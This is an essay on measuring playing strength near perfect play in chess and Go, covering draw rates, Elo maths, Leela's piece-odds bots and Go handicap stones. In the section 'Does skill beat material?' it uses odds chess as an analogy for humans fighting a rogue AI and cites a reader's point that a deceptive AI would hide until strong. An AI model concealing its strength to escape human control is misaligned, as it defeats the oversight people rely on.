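Most chess players and programmers believe that chess is a draw under perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no opponent, however strong, can beat a player who never makes a losing mistake.

With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. A slightly inferior move usually leaves a drawn position drawn, so a stronger player can choose better moves all game and still get only half a point. To win from a drawn position, the stronger player needs the opponent to make a move that turns the draw into a loss. As engines make fewer such moves, extra skill earns fewer points, even if engines could still play much better.

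### What a few wins are worth

Suppose a player wins a share w of the games against some opponent and draws the rest. The player's score is (1 + w)/2, and the Elo formula turns this into a rating gap of

gap = 400 × log₁₀((1 + w) / (1 − w))

| Wins | Draws | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 50.5% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 10% | 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 191 |

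When two players are nearly equal, each extra percentage point of wins instead of draws is worth about 3.5 rating points. A perfect player whose opponent makes a losing mistake once in a hundred games would therefore be rated only about 3.5 points higher. The blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical match with 12 wins, no losses and 123,765 draws. The winner would be rated 0.03 points higher, even if it played perfectly and the loser almost perfectly.

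### How often strong players draw

*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) reports that in classical chess, where games last hours, up to about 65 to 75% of games between elite humans and 95% of games between top engines are draws. The human figure partly reflects caution, since two grandmasters can agree to a draw whenever they think the position is level. The paper found a much lower draw rate among high-rated players in recent games, which it attributes partly to the 2026 Candidates Tournament. That tournament picks the challenger for the world title, and a win there is worth far more than a draw.

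If all chess players improve together, their ratings stay the same, but their draw rate can reveal the improvement. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that the draw rate in human classical chess rose by about four percentage points after a technology change around the time of the Covid pandemic. Players rated 2000 after the change drew like players rated 2144 before it, and players rated 1700 drew like earlier players rated 1906. The paper concludes that a given rating now represents stronger play.

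Draws kept the rating gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish small. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 in a 1,000-game match, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. It won about 26 games for every one it lost, but its score of 57.45% corresponds to a gap of only 52 Elo points. Deep Blue's one-point win over Kasparov in six games corresponds to a gap of 58.

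Draws are at least as common in correspondence chess, where players can take days or weeks over a move and are usually allowed to use engines. About 95% of games between top-rated players in the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) are draws, according to Glickman (2025), *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*. The ICCF asked Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician, to replace its rating system because ratings at the top had stopped moving. When two players with equal Elo ratings draw, neither rating changes. If a 2600-rated player draws with a 2500-rated one, the higher-rated player loses points, so with constant draws their ratings converge whatever their real difference in skill.

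Glickman's system lets the chance of a draw depend on strength. For two equal players rated R, the chance is

P(draw) = e^x / (2 + e^x), where x = 0.353 + 0.570 × (R − 1500)/173.7

He chose the constants to predict results in a set of 392,658 games from 2016 to 2022. They give a draw rate of 42% at a rating of 1500 and 95% at 2500. With these constants, a draw between top players barely changes either rating, because the model predicts it. The ICCF wanted draws at the top to count for more and disliked that many strong players would have been rated above 3000. It instead adopted constants that give draw rates of 60% and 80%, even though they predict results less well.

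The evidence on recent correspondence world championships is thinner. In the lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, one poster says that one final had decisive games only because a player died. Another replies that the earlier rounds still produce wins and losses. A response to that post says its example dates from 2017 to 2020, before Stockfish had a neural network. Nobody in the thread gives a full count.

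Stronger players seem to draw more often, but how often also depends on who is playing, not on rating alone. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) tested weakened versions of Stockfish against themselves. Draws rose from 1.1% at a nominal rating of 1320 to 12.8% at 2000 and 16.2% at 2500. Glickman's model gives 95% for correspondence players rated 2500. The Stockfish figures did not reproduce on different hardware with independently written software.

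### How testers get a signal

According to a poster in the same lichess thread, in June 2023 the Stockfish team stopped using balanced openings in the regression tests that check whether a new version is better, because decisive games had become so rare that the tests wasted computing time.

Testers now mostly use *unbalanced openings*, which put one side close to losing. The two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so each gets the better side once. Suppose that Black never wins, and that White wins with probability p when engine A plays White and q when engine B does. A's average score is then 0.5 + (p − q)/4. In a balanced opening with p = 2% and q = 1%, that score puts A 1.7 Elo points ahead. In an unbalanced opening with p = 60% and q = 40%, A is 35 Elo points ahead. If the opening is too one-sided, both engines win with White and the difference between their scores disappears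 again.

The assumption that Black never wins nearly holds in top engine matches. The final of the Top Chess Engine Championship uses 50 preset openings, each played from both sides. *Fairer Chess* (2021) noted that most of the games were still draws and that Black had not won any in the previous two finals. Pohl's *SPCC* describes a rating list that uses only unbalanced openings and also counts results by pairs of games.

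Stockfish's release notes also report results in game pairs. Against its predecessor, Stockfish 16 won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost, Stockfish 17 up to 4.5 times as many, Stockfish 18 four times and Stockfish 19 more than three times. The pair ratio has therefore fallen by about three quarters, while the claimed Elo gains have barely changed, at up to 50, 46, 46 and 44 points, so neither measure can replace the other.

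Another method is to ignore draws and rate only the decisive games. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Blass (2021) suggests thinking of this as a game in which the players start again after every draw until somebody wins. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, replies that such ratings are known as WILO, for wins and losses, and that WILO gains do not shrink at longer time controls. Ed Schröder, another engine programmer, posted a list calculated this way, with Stockfish 13 at 4098 and Stockfish 10 at 3601, a gap of 497 points. On the Computer Chess Index, which counts draws, the same versions are 147 to 234 points apart, depending on the time control.

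Ignoring draws can also exaggerate the gap between players. AlphaZero's 155 wins and 6 losses against Stockfish would put it 565 Elo points ahead instead of 52. A player with one win and 999 draws would be rated infinitely stronger than the opponent, even though the win could have been luck.

*Normalised Elo* keeps the draws but adjusts for how little the results vary. It divides a player's edge in average score by the standard deviation of a single result, then multiplies by 347 to get numbers that look like Elo points. If a player wins a share w of games and draws the rest, the edge divided by the standard deviation is √(w/(1 − w)). Winning 1% of games therefore gives 35 normalised points, compared with 3.5 ordinary Elo points, and winning 10% gives 116, compared with 35.

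The number of games needed to detect an edge depends on this same ratio. For the edge to reach two standard errors, a test needs about 400 games if the stronger engine wins 1% of games and about 36 if it wins 10%. Pohl brings up normalised Elo in *SF18 finally coming* (2026), a forum thread about when Stockfish 18 would be released. Normalised Elo measures how easily developers can detect an improvement, not how many points the improvement earns.

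### Hidden headroom or a different game?

Unbalanced openings show that engines still make mistakes. If an opening is a win for White, two perfect engines would each win with White and the pair would end 1–1. If it is a draw, both games would be drawn and the pair would again end 1–1. So whenever one engine wins a pair, as Stockfish 19 can against Stockfish 18, at least one of them must have made a mistake that changed a result at the speed they were playing.

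But these positions come up only if a player chooses a poor opening or a tester imposes one. An engine could get much better at defending them and still score almost the same from the normal starting position, where its opponent would avoid them. The tests therefore show much more room to improve the quality of play than the results.

Changing the rules is a more drastic step. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to study nine variants of chess. They trained a separate AlphaZero from scratch on each variant and on normal chess, then had each play itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute. They varied the opening moves at random so that the games would not all be the same.

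Four variants had fewer draws than normal chess: no castling, stalemate counted as a win, and two that give pawns more chances to move two squares. The journal version, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, gives a probability of at least 99.9% that each is less drawish than normal chess at one second a move, and at least 87% at one minute. The effect can be small. Counting stalemate as a win, an old proposal for reducing draws, led to 2.4% fewer draws at one second and 0.8% fewer at one minute.

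In every variant, longer thinking led to more draws and moved White's score closer to 50%:

| Rules | White's score, 1 second a move | White's score, 1 minute a move |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Pawns may always move two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% |

Tomašev and colleagues think this suggests that the variants are also draws under perfect play, and that some are just harder to play well. If so, the extra wins come from mistakes that more calculation would remove, and draws still limit winning in these variants, but at a higher level of skill.

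The first no-castling tournament between human players, held in Chennai in January 2020, had 89% decisive games. In *Kramnik And AlphaZero*, Kramnik argues for the variant partly because players cannot rely on memorised patterns and have to think for themselves from the start. That advantage would fade as people studied the new game. No-castling chess may well be more fun to play and watch, but it has its own perfect play, so its results don't show how much room for improvement is left in ordinary chess.

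### Estimates of a perfect player's rating

People have tried to put a number on perfect chess in several ways, with very different answers:

| Method | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Assume Stockfish 17 scores at least 25% against anyone | at most the 3800s |
| Friedel's estimate, based on chess being a draw | about 4000 |
| Extend the trend in draw rates to 100% | about 5,200 |
| Extend the gain per ply of search to 80 plies | about 6,900 |
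| Compare with a player who picks among three sensible moves at random | at most about 10,600 |
| Compare with a player who picks any legal move at random | at most about 25,300 |

In the notes to his University at Buffalo seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Kenneth Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. By the Elo formula, no opponent can then be rated more than 191 points above it. He thinks it plausible that the best engines already meet this standard with two hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, as long as they vary their play a little. Otherwise, an opponent who knew the program could steer the game towards positions where it makes mistakes.

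This estimate is the most useful one because a match could refute it. Regan's assumption would be false if a future engine scored 80% against Stockfish 17 from the normal starting position under those conditions. That looks unlikely because decisive games are rare in top correspondence chess. The estimate limits how far above Stockfish 17 an engine could be rated, so the figure of "the 3800s" depends on which rating list one starts from.

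Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that an engine that calculates deeply enough can steer any game to at least a draw, and that this happens at around Elo 4000. In the article, Friedel interviews ChatGPT, which retells a story about him asking Ken Thompson, who built the first endgame databases, whether a computer that knew every position would play its first move and announce mate. Thompson said no. The story supports the idea that chess is a draw, but it gives no rating.

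Friedel's argument is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling should be 4000. Stockfish 18 is already rated 4093 on Banks's list for Fischer random chess, mostly because that list has a high zero point. One reader commented that a similar calculation around 2010, based on how draw rates rise with rating and thinking time, had put the ceiling at about 3800, and that 3700 now seems more accurate.

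Jeremy Rutman also used draw rates. His straight-line fit to results from humans and engines reaches 100% draws at a rating of 5,237. This estimate is very sensitive to the data. A line through 70% at 2,800 and 95% at 3,700, roughly the figures for elite humans and top engines, reaches 100% at about 3,900. There is also no good reason to expect a straight line. In Glickman's model, the draw rate reaches 99% at about 3,000 on the correspondence scale, 99.9% at 3,700 and 99.99% at 4,400, but never reaches 100%.

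The search-depth estimate is based on a 2013 study by Ferreira, in which the engine Houdini played 24,000 games against itself at depths of 6 to 20 plies. Each extra ply was worth about 66 rating points, and the deepest version was rated about 2894. If every game ended within 80 plies, adding 60 plies of depth at that rate would give a rating of 6,872. But games between computers average about 128 plies, and using that figure instead raises the estimate to just over 10,000.

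The gain per ply also shrinks as engines improve. Stockfish 14 searched 8.5 plies deeper on twenty processor cores than on one, which would add 564 points at Ferreira's rate. In the matches with extra thinking time, it gained only 112 points from sixteen times as much time.

Comparing perfect play with random play gives an upper bound on the rating of perfect play. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, each position has 35 legal moves, and only one of them avoids losing. A random player would find all the right moves with probability (1/35)^40, or about 2 × 10^−62. Drawing that often puts the random player about 24,800 points below perfect play. One tournament of odd chess programs rated random play at 477, so the upper bound is about 25,300.

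A player who chooses at random among three sensible moves in each position, instead of 35, would be about 7,750 points below perfect play. Carlsen is surely better than that player, so perfect play should be at most 7,750 points above his peak of 2882, or about 10,600. If games last 64 moves, this limit rises to about 15,200. The reasoning is valid if the Elo formula holds for scores this tiny, but nobody could test that.

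Extrapolation is unreliable even within Regan's method of rating players by their moves. In his notes, extending a straight line to zero average error gave a rating of 3,193 for games from the second half of 2024, while a curve fitted to games from January 2025 gave about 3,500. Extending the share of moves that match the engine's first choice to 100% gave over 5,000, although top engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time. The engine he used for the analysis plays at about 3,100 to 3,200, and he warns that ratings above 3,100 need other evidence.

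The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Regan asks how badly the best current engine could lose in a direct match. The search-depth method assumes that the gain per ply measured between 6 and 20 plies stays the same up to 80, so its total can be far larger than any gap a direct match would show. Draws widen this difference, because an engine that hardly ever loses stays close in rating to any opponent, however strong.

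### Which perfect player?

Many different ways of playing also count as perfect play. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally perfect, and almost every first move in chess probably keeps the draw.

One perfect player might therefore choose at random among the drawing moves. It would never lose from the starting position, but it would often drift into passive positions and give its opponents few chances to go wrong. If it played a pool of engines all rated 3,700, won 1% of its games and drew the rest, it would be rated about 3,703. An imperfect engine that scored 60% against the same pool would rank higher, at about 3,770, even though it can lose.

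Another perfect player might use Stockfish to choose among the drawing moves. It would never make a losing mistake either, but it would give its opponents harder positions than the random player does, so it should win more often and could have a much higher rating. Similarly, opening in the corner in tic-tac-toe beats more weak opponents than opening in the centre, though both moves are perfect.

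A player could score even more by giving up perfect play. If it knew that Stockfish would miss the refutation of some losing move, it could play that move to reach a position that Stockfish handles badly. It might then outscore every perfect player against Stockfish but still lose to any of them in a direct match. Leela's developers have used a practical version of this idea, training networks to beat humans while starting without a queen.

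## Chess engines that start without a piece

In a game at *piece odds*, the stronger side starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. This brings the score between a grandmaster and a top engine closer to 50%, where the size of the gap can be measured. The players can increase the handicap until they are evenly matched. Go players give the weaker side extra stones for the same purpose.

A human with an extra knight should win with perfect play. Nobody has proved this, but chess players take it for granted. If it is true, the engine starts in a lost position and can draw or win only if the human makes mistakes. A perfect player with the extra knight would therefore score 100% against any engine. If a grandmaster scores 30%, the other 70% is room for improvement, however strong or weak the engine is.

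In a lost position every move loses, so they all count as perfect, and perfect play doesn't help the engine choose between them. It has to judge how likely the human is to make a mistake after each move, and an engine with a very high rating can be poor at this.

### How the Leela bots play for mistakes

Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will answer with the best reply the search can find. That works well against an equal opponent, but when Stockfish is a knight down, its search finds a refutation to almost every trap, so it rejects the trap and plays whatever loses most slowly. It also has no special reason to avoid exchanges, which help the side with more pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela odds bots, points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The bots are versions of Leela Chess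 Zero that anyone can challenge on the free chess server Lichess.

For their first year, the bots used ordinary Leela networks with a *contempt* setting, which is the engine's assumed rating advantage over its opponent. Leela adjusts its estimates of wins, draws and losses to reflect this advantage, which leads it to avoid exchanges. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives one early configuration with contempt set to 450 points.

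Contempt worked less well as more pieces were removed. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that a network without its bishops played as if they were still on the board and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence caused. Other contributors then trained networks for odds positions, using games in which White is the stronger player. These networks need less search to find reasonable moves, and Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they were much stronger than networks using contempt alone.

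At queen odds, Leela got better as it examined more positions, or *nodes*, up to about 800 per move, and then got worse. The peak came at around 10,000 nodes for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. With more search than that, Leela found the refutations of its own traps and began to play like an ordinary engine.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a fix that changes how Leela searches the opponent's replies. The search normally spends more and more of its visits on whichever reply turns out best for the opponent. With search-contempt, it does this only for a fixed number of visits to each position where the opponent is to move, then divides all later visits among the replies in the same proportions. The early visits mostly follow the network's initial move probabilities, so they approximate the choices of a player who hasn't calculated everything. Leela still searches its own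 moves in full.

Suppose a trap has two replies, a natural one that gives Leela an average score of 0.6 and a hidden refutation that gives it 0. Of the first five visits, four go to the natural reply. Ordinary search then finds the refutation, moves almost all its visits there, and values the trap at close to 0. Search-contempt keeps the 4:1 split and values the trap at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the best quiet move is worth 0.1, ordinary search plays the quiet move and search-contempt sets the trap.

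Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search, wins | Search-contempt, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If these percentages are average scores, search-contempt adds about 160 rating points at 800 nodes and about 450 at 20,000. Joshi reports that the bots gained around 150 points against humans online.

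When Joshi had Leela play itself from the normal starting position with ordinary search, most games were draws. With the freeze set at five to eight visits, about half the games were decisive. He explains that each side then plays moves that are good against a weak opponent but can be objectively bad. The odds bots therefore rely on exploitative play, which a perfect opponent would punish.

### Match results

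In the table, 3+2 means three minutes per player for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Draws count as half a point.

| Human side | Date | Handicap | Time | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Fast, mixed | 7 out of 10 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | Fast, mixed | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5 out of 8 |
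| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5 out of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 2 out of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Summer 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Jerusalem players | November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 9 out of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 20 out of 34 |

According to Sadler's *GM David Navara* (2024), the first of these matches grew out of Leela's contempt feature. By the time Liang played, the bot had a dedicated odds network. Liang and Navara had almost identical ratings, but Navara scored 70% and Liang 32%, a difference of about 280 rating points. That estimate is rough because it comes from 24 games at varying speeds.

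Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world, and he won his first game. He then lost thirteen of the next fifteen, including ten in a row. "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all," he says in Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. According to Kaufman's posts in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), his 12.5% score was better than that of other players from the world top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of the engine, without a win.

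Kaufman also notes that Nakamura resigned some games early because he only wanted a second win. With more patience he might have scored 3 out of 16, which corresponds to a deficit of 255 points. Kaufman estimates that tripling the time, to about 10+5, would be worth about 200 points to Nakamura, so a match at that speed should be close. Nakamura lost the later rook-odds match even though he had White in eight of the fourteen games, an extra advantage that the Leela project puts at around 100 points.

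Benjamin's match against Leela was the first at classical speed. He had a rating of 2473 and had advised IBM's Deep Blue team for its 1997 match against Kasparov. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela searched 20,000 nodes and replied almost at once. Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. Leela's score corresponds to a performance rating of about 2430.

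In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman writes that the team raised Leela's limit to 30,000 nodes after the first day. Leela then scored one win and four draws, though he concedes that this might be a coincidence. It broke even when it started without the kingside knight but struggled without the queenside one.

The largest classical test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 17 players with an average rating of 2166 played 31 games against Leela, which started without a rook. The time control was 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. It moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on one graphics card. The players competed for prize money.

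The estimate of 2321 is uncertain, and chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 2220 and 2460. It may also be too low because twelve of the players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings. Against titled players only, Leela performed at 2417. Kaufman says this is normal, because Leela's settings let it accept an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on.

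Kaufman measured the humans' accuracy by how closely their moves matched Stockfish's evaluations. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Winners simplified into winning endings, while losers usually went wrong in complications that a master could have worked out with enough time.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a plus score (more wins than losses) over 30 consecutive games, played within 16 hours, against a bot that gives up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly at 3+0, so Kaufman allowed 3+1. Several grandmasters then failed before Xiong, who has a blitz rating over 2700, won the prize. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average. The next challenge began on 21 March and offered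 $300 to the first player to make a plus score with at least ten wins, at 3+0, against a bot that starts without its two knights.

### Break-even ratings

These are the human ratings at which Kaufman and the project expect an even match:

| Handicap | Classical, 90+30 | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | About 2600 | Above the best humans |
| Rook | About 2400 | About 2900 |
| Two knights | About 2000 | – |
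| Queen for knight | – | About 2600 |
| Queen | – | Close to 2400 |

The blitz rating for rook odds comes from 59 games, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters from the world top 50. The engine's classical performance rating of 2321 is 588 points lower. Kaufman rounds this gap to 600 and compares it with the usual estimate that people play 500 points better at classical than at blitz speed. He suggests that the gap is larger when the engine gives odds.

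The evidence that odds make thinking time more valuable than usual is weak. Leela's performance rises with the strength of its opponents, and the blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, compared with 2166 in Jerusalem. If the classical figure is the 2417 against titled players, the difference is 492 points. So an extra hour and a half of thinking is worth about 500 to 600 points to a human with an extra rook, which may be no more than usual.

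Break-even ratings can also place humans and engines on one scale without relying on a chain of engine games. Blass's *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* quotes a table that values a knight at 800 rating points and a rook at 1,250. Adding these values to the classical break-even ratings gives an engine strength of 3400 from knight odds and 3650 from rook odds, about 520 to 770 points above Carlsen's peak. The gap based on the rating lists was 728 to 1,211 points.

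This estimate is also shaky because a handicap's value depends on the level of play. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes Kaufman's view that a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master (a title usually held by players around 2400), about 600 when the weaker player is at 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who often blunder pieces anyway. The odds bots also specialize in odds games, so adding the value of a knight to their break-even rating may overstate their strength in even games.

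Nearly all these figures come from the project. Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers, chooses their networks and settings, and reports the results. Chessdom's account of the Nakamura match reprints Kaufman's summary under someone else's name, so it isn't an independent count. The games are public on Lichess, so anybody can check the wins and losses, but the break-even ratings depend more on Kaufman's judgement.

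In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington argues that blitz proves nothing because it is too easy to blunder, and he asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that titled players rarely play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepts that a bot's rating would fall by several hundred points at long time controls, and says that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a 2200-rated player at 30+10.

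Blitz results show that human headroom in blitz is very large, though Whittington is right that they don't show how a grandmaster would do with hours to think. The headroom is smaller in longer games, but it doesn't disappear. In Jerusalem, players of about master strength scored only 29% against an engine that started without a rook, with 90 minutes for each side.

### Does skill beat material?

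titotal, a blogger, used piece odds in an argument about AI. Robert Miles had compared a war between humanity and a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said that one can't expect to win against a superior opponent. titotal wanted to know how much extra material would change that. With an estimated rating of about 1100, titotal played Stockfish 14 on Lichess's strongest setting, which allows it one second a move.

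With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Exchanges increase the human's relative advantage. On the usual scale, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so the human starts with 30% more. After both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the human has 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50% more. With two extra bishops, titotal won about half the games. With an extra rook, titotal needed around 50 games to get a single win, because a rook sits in the corner for most of the opening and the two sides were in effect level until late in the game. With an extra knight, titotal had no realistic chance of winning.

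titotal concluded that enough material beats any amount of skill, and that humans with far more resources than a rogue AI might defeat it if they discovered it early. The post concedes that the experiment says very little about how large the advantage would have to be. War involves secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, the AI might depend on humans for its electricity and computers.

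Many readers replied that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It plays as if a beginner would find every refutation, and its developers had not optimised it for positions with a queen missing. These readers predicted that an engine designed to exploit human mistakes would do far better.

The Leela bots have proved them right. The first queen-odds version, which used only contempt, played at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. On that scale titotal was rated 1600, which predicts a score of about 24% against the bot, compared with titotal's 90% against Stockfish. The score might have been higher in practice, since titotal mentions no time limit.

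Later versions of Leela are much stronger. By Kaufman's count in January 2025, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 one-minute games at queen odds against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. By the end of that year, he thought a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz. By titotal's figures, having an extra queen instead of an extra rook was worth about 1,150 rating points against Stockfish, but the Leela project's piece values put the difference at only about 310 points against its bots.

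The experiment by titotal measured how badly Stockfish plays without a queen, and it greatly underestimated how large a material deficit skill can overcome. It is still true that for any given player, some handicap is too large for any engine to overcome. LeelaPieceOdds offers setups without a queen and both rooks, because many people lose even with an extra queen. The classical results show that more time to think also helps the side with more material.

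Nobody knows how large a handicap the best engine could give. Kaufman's team expects Leela to beat top players at rook odds in classical games one day. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, guessed a month before it that the limit lies between two pawns and a knight. He also argued that top players would learn from a first match and do better in a second. The Jerusalem results don't settle how large the limit is, because no grandmasters played, but they make rook odds against the very best look less absurd than many players thought.

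There is some evidence that human players learn to do better against these bots. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against the queen-for-knight bot and still won the prize. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* is a player's account of finding by trial and error that the knight-odds bot would enter a sharp old opening he had studied, and of beating it after several failed attempts. But Leela's developers have also improved it by hundreds of points in two years, while Stockfish gains a few dozen with each version. In Joshi's test, more search still produced large gains at 20,000 nodes.

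How well these results apply to a conflict between humans and an AI depends on how closely a missing queen resembles a real disadvantage. In chess the organisers impose the handicap and the game starts at once. One reader of titotal's post objected that an AI able to deceive people wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak, so it would never have to fight at such a disadvantage. Another pointed out that people still reliably win strategy video games at high difficulty settings that give the computer player far more resources.

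Other differences between odds chess and a real conflict favour humans. The odds bots had played over a million games by December 2025, and their developers adjusted them along the way. An AI in a single real conflict might have far less practice at exploiting its opponents' mistakes. In chess, the human also can't call for help, take a week over a move or bring on more pieces.

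## Handicap stones between Go programs and professionals

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with *handicap stones*, extra stones placed on the board before White's first move. The number of handicap stones needed for each side to win about half the games measures the difference in strength.

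### Komi and the value of a stone

Black moves first, which is an advantage even without a handicap. To make up for it, White gets extra points called *komi*. The Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz in an August 2026 interview that he thinks the first komi was about 3.5 points, and that players have since raised it to around 7.5, which they now consider fair. The half point prevents draws.

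Komi also shows what a stone is worth. If a komi of 7 points is fair, the player about to move on an empty board is 7 points ahead. A player who passes gives the opponent that advantage, so passing on the first move loses about 14 points. Morse also values a full stone at about 14 points.

Starting with two handicap stones is the same as Black playing a move, White passing, and Black playing again. This would give Black 7 points for moving first and 14 for White's pass, or 21 in all. Strong programs estimate Black's lead at about 18.5 points, after subtracting the half point of komi that White still gets in a handicap game, so the second stone seems to be worth a little less than 14 points. A reader of Go Magic's online course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) got a similar estimate of 19 points from a program. If each further stone adds 12 to 14 points, three stones are worth about 32 and four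 about 45.

The head start can also be points instead of stones. Morse practises against the program KataGo with 35 points of komi in his favour so that he can play a normal opening.

### A finer scale than chess

Organisers can adjust a Go handicap one point at a time, whereas the usual steps in chess are whole pieces, worth hundreds of rating points each. Draws can also hide small differences in skill, but a half point in the komi prevents them in Go. A one-point mistake in a close game therefore changes the result.

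The final margin in Go gives information that a chess result lacks. If a chess engine starts without a knight, perfect play gives it no way to choose between its moves, because they all lead to the same result. In Go, one can define the best move as the one that leads to the best final score, whether the player is level or 18 points behind. One can then ask how many points a player loses over a whole game.

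The margin of victory can be a misleading measure of skill. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat top professionals, chose the moves with the highest chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it often gave away points when it was ahead. KataGo also uses its estimate of the score when choosing moves, so its margins are a better measure of skill. Human players who are ahead also give up points to keep the position simple.

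### AlphaGo's matches and DeepMind's stones

According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the programs Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten professionals ranked 9 dan, the highest rank, before AlphaGo, but only with a head start of four or five stones. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 on even terms. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan Korean professional and one of the best players in the world, 4–1. According to Wikipedia, White's komi in that match was 7.5 points and each side had two hours plus overtime.

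A 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points, but five games give only a rough estimate. Around the following New Year, an updated AlphaGo won all 60 of its unofficial online games against leading professionals, including the world champion Ke Jie (Fortune, 2017). A player with a lead of under about 516 Elo points would win all 60 games less than 5% of the time. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in a formal match, again on even terms.

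DeepMind also measured the gaps between its own versions in stones. Andy Okun, who reported from the Ke Jie match, writes that David Silver, the project's lead researcher, gave the figures in a talk. Silver said the version that beat Fan Hui could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone. The version that beat Lee Sedol could give three stones to the Fan Hui version, and AlphaGo Master, which won the 60 online games, was three stones stronger than the Lee Sedol version.

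If stones added up, Master would be ten stones above Zen. Top professionals were four or five stones above Zen, so Master would be five or six stones above them. In 2026, The Korea Times mentioned a similar guess by some analysts that the best human might need six stones.

Silver warned that handicap stones between programs might not convert directly into handicap stones between a program and a person. Professionals at the event suggested that a possible reason is that AlphaGo plays slackly when ahead. A version of AlphaGo that starts with three extra stones is far ahead from the first move, so it may give up its lead more easily than a human would. Adding up such stones would then exaggerate the gap between programs and humans, and the few games in which programs have given stones to professionals suggest that it does.

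### What a stone is worth in rating points

In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi read DeepMind's chart by eye and estimated the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo at about 3,700 Elo and Master at about 4,800. The two versions were three stones apart, so a stone between them is worth about 367 points. The same poster says a stone is worth about 230 points among strong amateurs on the Go server KGS.

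Stronger players are more consistent, which would explain the difference. Suppose the final margin between two players varies from game to game along a bell curve, and that a stone shifts the whole curve by 14 points. How often the shift changes the winner depends on the curve's width:

| Standard deviation of the margin | Chance that an equal player wins with 14 extra points | Value of the stone in Elo |
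|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 69% | 140 |
| 14 points | 84% | 290 |
| 7 points | 98% | 650 |

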